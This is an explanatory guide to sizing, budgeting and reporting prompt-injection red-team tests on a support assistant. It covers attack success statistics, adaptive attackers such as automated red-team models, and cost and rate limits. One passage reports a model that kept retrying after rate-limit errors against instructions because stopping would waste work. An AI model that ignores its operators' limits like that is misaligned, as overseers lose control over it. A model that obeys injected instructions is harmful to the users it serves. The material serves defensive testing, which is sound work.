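Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%, though the true rate could be zero. If the true rate were above the bound, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

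A 1% success rate is not very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which comes to 63% for 100 tries at 1%. The attacker can also spread the tries across many targets. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model) that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each assistant had a 0.1% chance of obeying the email, the chance that at least one did would also be 63%.

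The testers need enough attempts for each route into the prompt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. At those rates, 300 attempts of each type would produce about 11 indirect successes and probably no direct ones. If the testers divide 300 attempts equally among tickets, documents, emails, web pages and chat, each route gets 60. If a route has no successes in 60 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 4.9%.

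### Why real attempts don't follow the formula

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Published results show how wrong these assumptions can be, but such results are scarce. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in mid-2026, only Anthropic's showed how success rates rose with repeated attempts.

Anthropic's early 2026 cards measured attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons in writing before it acts, the success rate after 100 attempts was 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February card) and 9.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 (May card). By July, Anthropic had dropped that benchmark because its models had almost reached the best possible score. The replacement, introduced with Claude Opus 5, stops at 15 attempts.

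| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38% and 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 57.5% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, newer benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 | 1.0% and 1.5% |

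The tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the models. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan later corrected grading errors in that benchmark, and such errors can affect a result more than the number of attempts does. The February card, which covers only indirect injection, gives 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts without extended thinking.

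Repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts because the average combines easy and hard cases. In the coding test of Opus 4.8, the attacker failed all 200 times in 17 of the 40 scenarios, and more attempts add little where an attack has almost no chance. Results were even more uneven in the computer-use test of Opus 5, where about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%. Testers who left it out would have found no successful attacks, even with 200 attempts at each of the other 13.

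Related tickets cause the same problem. The 300 attempts might be 30 tickets, each sent ten times. If a ticket fails once because the model recognises the trick, it will probably fail the other nine times too. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, 300 attempts count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. When every attempt fails, the testers can't estimate ρ, because the results don't vary. Counting only the 30 different tickets is safer and gives a bound of 9.5%.

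The assumption is more dangerously wrong when an attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo's attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first but 78.5% in conversations of several turns. Success also depends on the attacker's skill. According to OpenAI, its automated attacker GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

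Anthropic's coding tests show how quickly a good result can become outdated. Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding, even with 200 attempts per goal, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version. Later in the year it trained another, which raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Both newer versions had trained on the scenarios they were tested on, which real attackers can't do, and an older model answered some of the requests. But the 2.68% rate was clearly a poor indication of what a better attacker could achieve.

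So 300 failures with a fixed set of tickets are evidence about similar tickets, but not about an attacker who studies the replies. Willison (2026) makes this point about a public assistant that had resisted 6,000 attempts. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate, but Willison argues that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through, and advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. A larger and more varied group of attackers does better. The newer benchmark builds on a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026).

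### How one attempt multiplies

If each attempt on the support assistant takes 8 model calls and 4 tool calls, 300 attempts take 2,400 model calls and 1,200 tool calls. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes automated set-ups in which one extra model writes the attacks and another grades the results. If each extra model makes one call per attempt, the total rises to 3,000 model calls.

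The number of tokens grows faster than the number of calls because the software sends the whole prompt again each time. If the prompt starts at 4,000 tokens and grows by 500 with every call, an attempt of eight calls makes the assistant read 46,000 tokens, and it might write 2,400. At invented prices of 3 euros per million tokens read and 15 euros per million written, one attempt costs about 17 cents and 300 attempts cost about 52 euros, excluding the cost of the attacking and grading models. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming* says that a run can cost anything from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

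Retries can multiply the calls again, usually when the provider is already overloaded. If the software tries each failing call three times and the test program runs each failed attempt three times, one call can become nine.

The speed of a test depends on how many attempts run in parallel. The number running equals the start rate multiplied by the duration of each attempt. If each attempt takes 20 seconds and five run at once, the testers can start 15 a minute and finish 300 in 20 minutes. Running them one at a time would take 100 minutes. At 15 attempts a minute, the assistant makes 120 model calls and 60 tool calls a minute.

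A cap on parallel attempts slows the test automatically when the service slows down. With a cap of five, attempts that take 40 seconds each run at only 7.5 a minute. But if a broken login makes each attempt fail after a second, the same cap allows 300 a minute, so the testers also need to limit how many attempts start per minute. Each parallel attempt also needs its own invented shop. Otherwise, an employee's request to deal with the open tickets could set off five attacks at once, and nobody could tell which one had worked.

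Putting these figures together shows what greater certainty costs:

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound per attempt | Attacker's chance in 100 tries at that bound | Model calls by the assistant | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | 240 | 2 minutes | 5 euros |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | 2,400 | 20 minutes | 52 euros |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 24,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 520 euros |
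| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 240,000 | 33 hours | 5,200 euros |

The bounds assume independent attempts, so they are the best case. Reducing the bound tenfold costs ten times as much, and even 30,000 failed attempts would not rule out success by a determined attacker. For large refunds, the company would do better to set a limit in the refund system, which testers can check with a few requests. Repeated attempts are more useful for comparing versions of the assistant or testing for faults that no simple rule can prevent.

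### Limits and where to enforce them

Limits belong in software that the model can't override. While monitoring its staff's use of Opus 4.8, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model kept retrying after "Too Many Requests" errors, despite instructions not to. Its written reasoning was that stopping would waste work.

| Limit | Where to enforce it | Example for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
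| Attempts | The test program's queue | 300 in total, 15 starts a minute |
| Turns | The test program | 10 messages from the attacker per attempt |
| Tokens | The gateway, plus a maximum reply length in each model request | 120,000 per attempt |
| Tool calls | The software that runs the tools | 12 per attempt |
| Time | A separate process that can end the attempt | 2 minutes |
| Parallel attempts | The test program | 5 |
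| Spending | The gateway, with a limit in the provider's account as a backup | 50 cents per attempt, 100 euros in total |
| Retries | The gateway | 2 per model call, and none for whole attempts |

The limits also affect what a test can find. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a safeguard that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth, so a test capped at three turns would miss that fault. Testers can run ordinary tickets first, note the highest use of each resource and set the limits well above it. If an attempt still reaches a limit, they record it as unfinished, not as a failed attack.

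Many testers run their attempts with an existing program, such as PyRIT, garak, Promptfoo or Inspect. Before relying on its settings, they need to know what each one counts. A limit of 300 "tests" might mean 300 attempts, or 300 attack texts, each sent in several variations. A token limit may leave out the attacking and grading models. A cap on parallel requests may apply to each model separately, and the program's report may count an interrupted attempt as a pass. Testers can check by setting each limit to one, starting a run against stubs and counting the calls at the gateway.

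### Keeping the spending limit from overshooting

A simple spending limit stops new attempts once the total reaches 100 euros, but attempts already running keep adding to the bill. The total can exceed the limit by up to the number of running attempts multiplied by the spending cap on each. With five running and a cap of 50 cents, the bill could reach 102.50 euros, and with 200 running and a cap of 5 euros, it could reach 1,100 euros.

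Late billing data make the overshoot worse. If the provider's usage page is ten minutes behind, the test program can start another 150 attempts before the page shows that the budget is spent, and these could add 75 euros. The gateway should keep its own count.

To prevent overshoot, the gateway can reserve the full 50 cents before each attempt starts. It allows the attempt only if the money already spent plus all current reservations, including the new one, is at most 100 euros. If an attempt ends up costing 17 cents, the gateway releases the other 33 when the attempt finishes. The gateway has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step, or two attempts could both reserve the last 50 cents.

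Reserving money for each attempt works only if no attempt can exceed its cap. Before each model call, the gateway calculates the call's maximum cost from the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the reply, and refuses the call if that is more than the attempt has left to spend. The cap must also cover retries, grading and any tools that charge a fee, such as one for sending text messages.

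### Sharing a quota with customers

A test can stay within budget and still harm real shops if they share a quota at the model provider. Suppose the provider allows 600 calls a minute and real shops make as many as 450. The test's 120 calls leave room for only 30 more, so a slightly busier morning would cause errors for shoppers. Providers may also limit tokens, and at an average of 5,750 tokens read per call, the test uses 690,000 a minute.

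A separate account with its own quota works best, unless the provider also applies one limit to the whole company. If testers have to share a quota with customers, the gateway can put customers' calls first and limit the test to a fixed fraction of the quota.

The test program should also slow down when errors or delays appear. After a "too many requests" error, it can wait for as long as the provider asks, halve the number of parallel attempts and add them back one at a time. A short random delay keeps the waiting attempts from all restarting together. The program should also monitor how long real shops wait for replies, because errors in the test's own calls are a late warning. If errors continue for five minutes, the program pauses until a person has checked the problem.

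Heavy load can also distort the results, because some applications switch to a backup model when the main one is busy. In Anthropic's coding test of Fable 5.1, safety filters rather than heavy load caused the switch, redirecting 95% of the answered requests to the older Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. Testers therefore have to record which model answered each call.

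### Testing for runaway consumption

An attacker may want only to run up the company's bill, for instance by sending the assistant into a loop of searches. Testers can look for this fault without running up the bill themselves by setting a low ceiling in a disposable tenant, such as 20 model calls, well above the eight that an ordinary ticket needs. An attack succeeds if it makes the assistant reach the ceiling.

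The testers should first check that the 20-call limit works. They can replace the search tool with a stub that always reports another page of results, then ask an ordinary question. The gateway should refuse the 21st call, end the attempt and alert someone, and no queued job should restart the search.

The testers then check the live settings for a limit on calls. If there isn't one, a loop that makes 20 calls in 50 seconds could make about 11,500 in an eight-hour night. They can report that estimate without running the loop for longer.

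### From one attempt to the full run

The first stage is a single attempt. The testers compare the gateway's log with their estimate of 8 model calls and 4 tool calls, check the cost, and confirm that they can restore the shop. If the log shows 12 model calls, they can find out why before they pay for the extra calls in 300 attempts.

The next step is a batch of about 20 attempts, run two at a time. This is enough to measure the usual cost and duration of an attempt, and it has an 88% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 10% of attempts. Someone then reads all 20 records to check the grading. In NVISO's demonstration on a deliberately vulnerable application, the grading model missed one successful attack, and correcting this raised the success rate from about 7% to 13%.

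A small batch can't reliably compare two attacks or two versions of the assistant. When NVISO switched to a strategy that revises failed attacks, the success rate rose to about 27%. The results would fit two successes in 15 test cases in the first run and four in 15 in the second. If so, the 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 40% and 8% to 55%, and chance alone could explain the difference.

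If a planted ticket works in the small batch, the company can repair the fault before paying for the full run. Otherwise the testers make 300 attempts, a total they set in advance, in blocks of 50. After each block they check the spending, errors and effect on real shops. A team that stops at its first success has shown that a fault exists, but a success on the twelfth attempt doesn't mean that one attempt in 12 succeeds. If the assistant's settings change during the run, the testers restart the count.

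If the testers send all the ticket attacks before the document attacks, documents could go untested if the money runs out. The testers can avoid this by first running the minimum number of attempts they have set for each route, as OWASP AI Exchange recommends, and then running the rest in random order.

### Reporting a test that ended on its budget

Suppose the money runs out after 217 attempts. The testers might report that they planned 300 attempts, finished 212 without a success, cut off five at a limit and never started 83. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate for the 212 is 1.4%. The five unfinished attempts could have been the most dangerous, since an assistant that follows an attacker's instructions may make more calls than one that ignores the ticket. The report should also give the rate if all five had succeeded, which is 2.3%.

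The testers also have to report how many different tickets they used, whether the attacker could revise them after a failure, and which routes fell short of the minimum. Results for each scenario should include the raw counts. One of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 had only 14 scenarios, so a single success in 200 attempts at one of them raised the share of scenarios with any success by seven percentage points.

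"No successful attack in 212 completed attempts" is an accurate headline, but "the assistant resisted prompt injection" overstates the result. If the company wants a tighter upper bound on the attack success rate, the report can include the cost of further testing. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take roughly 2,800 more attempts, all unsuccessful, and cost about 480 euros at 17 cents per attempt.
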